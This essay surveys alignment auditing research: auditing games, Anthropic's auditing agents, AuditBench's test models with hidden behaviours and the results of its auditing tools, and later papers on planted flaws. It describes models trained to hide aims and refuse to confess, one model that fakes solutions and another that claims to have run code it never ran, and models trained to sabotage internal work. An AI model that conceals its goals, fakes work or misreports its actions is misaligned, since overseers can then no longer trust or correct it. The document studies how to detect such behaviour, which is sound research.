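People can't play the same auditing game twice, because after the first time they know the answer. Recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is also nearly impossible, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). But researchers can rerun an AI auditor as often as they like, because each run starts afresh. Anthropic's auditor solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and in 42% when the team ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings.

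Researchers can measure a tool's value by repeating an audit many times. If an auditor finds the flaw in 30 of 100 runs by conversation alone, and in 45 of 100 with a new interpretability tool, the tool has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. A researcher could check this several times during a project instead of waiting for the reviews.

Building test models takes a lot of labor, however. Marks estimates that the first one took 8 to 12 person-months, and that he could now make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3. About 30% of the original time probably went into developing and testing one training method, which later projects can reuse. That accounts for less than half of the time saved, so most of the saving presumably comes from experience. A newcomer might therefore save less time.

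### Ngo's objection

In the discussion of the post, the researcher Richard Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that great advances introduce new concepts, which nobody can score on the old scale. Before Darwin, predicting which open questions in biology a theory of evolution would answer would have been about as hard as inventing the theory. Ngo also thinks alignment is such a serious problem partly because machine learning has pursued higher scores instead of deep explanations, and that alignment researchers therefore should not imitate it.

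He was especially concerned about junior researchers. He wanted them to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else and to learn to judge research for themselves, instead of optimising a proxy somebody else designed. He thought bad metrics were worse than none because they lead people astray, and that it was appropriate for newcomers to be unsure what to work on in such a confusing field.

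Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but he had proposed a particular measure and wanted to hear what was wrong with it. He thought Ngo's argument would count equally against proposing any concrete problem, with or without a metric. He also argued that people can show an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can. The atomic physicists of 1945 did this by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

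The bomb is a convenient example because nobody needed a proxy to see that it had worked. Winning an auditing game is impressive only if the test model resembles the systems that matter. Ngo's examples are also selective, since few researchers will make discoveries like Darwin's, and the rest may benefit from working on a shared problem. The history of sparse autoencoders gives each side some support, because reconstruction scores misled researchers, who then used another measurement to correct the mistake.

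Ren and colleagues, who found that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability, go much further than Marks. They want measurement to replace alignment theory, by which they mean verbal arguments about which research will make AI safe. Their results give good reason to distrust such arguments, since a benchmark's name and purpose often misrepresented what it measured. But researchers can't use measurement to decide which dangers to look for. Somebody had to argue that a model might conceal its aims before anyone had a reason to build a test model that did.

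### Whether the test models resemble dangerous ones

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, liked the proposal but worried that the test models would differ too much from the cases that concern him most. Current AI systems are generally bad at concealing secret aims, so simply questioning them works very well. Greenblatt does not expect questioning to work on the most worrying systems. If he is right, researchers could spend years improving tools that succeed only because today's models conceal their aims poorly.

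Fabien Roger, who also joined the discussion, thought that building good test models was the hardest and most valuable part of the work, and that automated auditors mattered much less. He expected most methods to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never, so he was less interested in a tool that raised an auditor's success from 50% to 60% than in one that obviously helped a lot. He thought researchers could often see such a large benefit without a full audit. Marks agreed about the test models but replied that without automated auditors, nobody could repeat the game often enough to measure progress with it.

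### What AuditBench found

Marks and his colleagues soon built much of what he had asked for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 test models that cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. The team then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

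At Marks's rate of 1.5 to 3 person-months each, 56 models would have taken 84 to 168 person-months. AuditBench generated most of its training material automatically, but its planted flaws were also simpler. Each AuditBench model has one specified behaviour, while the model in the first game had a general aim that led to bad behaviour nobody had directly trained. Some of the reduction in labour may therefore come from choosing flaws that are easy to plant.

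The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model, and the team gives it one additional tool at a time. It ends each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if a judge model rates any of them correct. With 16 runs on each model, there are 896 trials per tool, far more than human teams could manage.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the auditor succeeded |
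|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the auditor begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Marks can use these results to answer Roger. Several tools produced useful clues but did not help the auditor, so testing the tools alone would have overrated them. For example, one model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in that model, but the auditor then asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. This failure may reflect the auditor's limits as much as the tool's, since a better auditor might have used the clue.

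Roger's expectation of large, obvious differences also held for some behaviours. On one of the models trained to be hostile to AI regulation, the auditor discovered the hostility in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools. An average over all 56 models hides differences like that.

Greenblatt's worry looks more serious after these results. The three best tools all prompt the model in unusual ways, an approach he expects to fail against a system that is good at hiding. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models to audit, which were trained on demonstrations and then given the more effective training against confession. A funder who looked only at the overall ranking might stop paying for tools that read activations, even though these could matter most once models' answers no longer reveal what they are hiding.

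The scoring also ignores false alarms. An auditor that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones scores the same as one that makes only the correct guess. In a real audit, somebody would have to check all ten, and there might be no hidden flaw to find.

### Who has used AuditBench since

Other researchers began to reuse AuditBench within months. In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues used it in *Introspection Adapters* to test a new tool. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a small add-on that makes each model describe its own behaviour. They then attached it to the AuditBench models, which had not been used to train it. With the add-on, the auditor succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. But the AuditBench paper now gives 58.0% for its best tool, which would reduce the lead to one point. The benchmark has only 14 behaviours,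 so a one-point difference means very little.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with a replica of the model from the first auditing game. With the add-on, the model admitted to 16 of 52 trained or related behaviours, compared with two without it. It never said that it was trying to please reward models, which was the aim behind all of them. A measure that counted admitted behaviours would have recorded a large improvement, even though the auditor still lacked the most important fact.

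Three members of this team had also worked on AuditBench, so their use of it doesn't show that the benchmark had spread far. Later uses are better evidence of that. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) copied AuditBench's training method to make new models with four behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used AuditBench's models to test whether a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They trained only a fraction of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour and measured how quickly the model learned it.

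In an initial check, only seven of the 13 AuditBench models screened clearly showed their supposed behaviours. These were smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B, not the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results, so the failures don't directly undermine those results. But they do show that researchers who download a test model can't assume it has the flaw it is supposed to have.

Kane and colleagues also studied flaws that nobody had planted, which Marks had said researchers would eventually need to do. One version of Qwen sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Training 5% of the adjustable weights brought this behaviour to 64% of the level that full training produced. The level stayed at zero for two behaviours that the model was not known to have. The method still requires the auditor to already suspect the right behaviour, and Marks thinks forming that suspicion is almost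 all of the work in an audit.

### Problems with planted flaws

Two other groups tested whether the way researchers plant a flaw affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still did far better on some models than on others. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training, often produced models that were harder to interpret. This supports Greenblatt's concern that success on test models may not carry over to real ones.

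*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that planting a flaw in a test model can damage its other abilities, which can make auditing tools seem less effective. For instance, some models trained only to answer yes or no gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one, so questioning them failed for a reason that would not apply to a normal chatbot. When the team retrained 80 models by a gentler method, one interpretability tool improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. Unrealistic test models can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is, and no simple correction will fix the scores.

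Both groups released their own test models, and neither used AuditBench's in its main experiments. Researchers are evidently willing to build new models when the existing ones don't suit their question. The groups' models have simpler quirks than the hidden aim in the first game, and many are small, which probably kept the cost down.

Anthropic has begun using auditing games to check its own procedures. In one, it gave a human auditor and an AI assistant five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage work inside the company, and asked them to identify which ones. Anthropic did not try to train those three to hide, so the game tests only whether the audit works in basic cases.

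The choice of measure will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how the company had Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures. An automated researcher told to raise a score may keep going after the score has stopped representing the real goal, when a human researcher might notice and change direction. This makes Ngo's warning about proxies more urgent.

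### Infrastructure, tractability or funding

The first auditing game is good evidence that existing infrastructure didn't lead Marks and his colleagues to this subject, because no suitable test model existed and they spent 8 to 12 person-months making one. The interpretability teams gave sparse autoencoders less priority, despite everything they had invested in them, and turned to work with clearer practical tests. To get results they could check, researchers made a large investment in the first case and set one aside in the second. The wish for checkable results seems to have influenced their choice of tools more than existing tools influenced their choice of research.

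AuditBench could still influence what researchers do next. Its freely available test models have made it easier to evaluate a new auditing tool, and their reuse suggests that researchers value this. But a list of papers that use AuditBench can't show what the researchers would otherwise have studied. Without it, Kane's team might have tested the same idea only on its own models, in which case the benchmark added an experiment to the paper without changing its subject. Comparing the topics of similarly funded groups before and after the release would provide better evidence. If many moved into auditing from unrelated subjects, the benchmark's availability would be a more convincing explanation for their choice of topic.

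Tractability is harder to separate from funding, because a tangible result encourages both the researcher and the funder. Wentworth's account relies on imagined researchers, and neither he nor Marks reports how grants affect which problems people choose. A funder could test this by choosing some newcomers by lot from equally promising applicants and giving them several years of support with no requirement to produce results. If they stayed with hard problems much longer than the other applicants, short grants would be a large part of why people turn to easier ones. If they switched just as quickly, that would favour Wentworth's story about Carol, or the simpler explanation that people stop working on problems they can't solve.

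Testing the effect of publication incentives requires a different comparison, because a researcher with a secure income may still want to publish papers. Company teams could provide evidence, since they can use an auditing tool on their own models whether or not they publish it. If they chose the same problems for unpublished work as academics choose for papers, publication incentives would be a less likely explanation for that choice. But companies have their own reasons to prefer quick results, such as an upcoming model release, so the comparison would need teams with similar deadlines.
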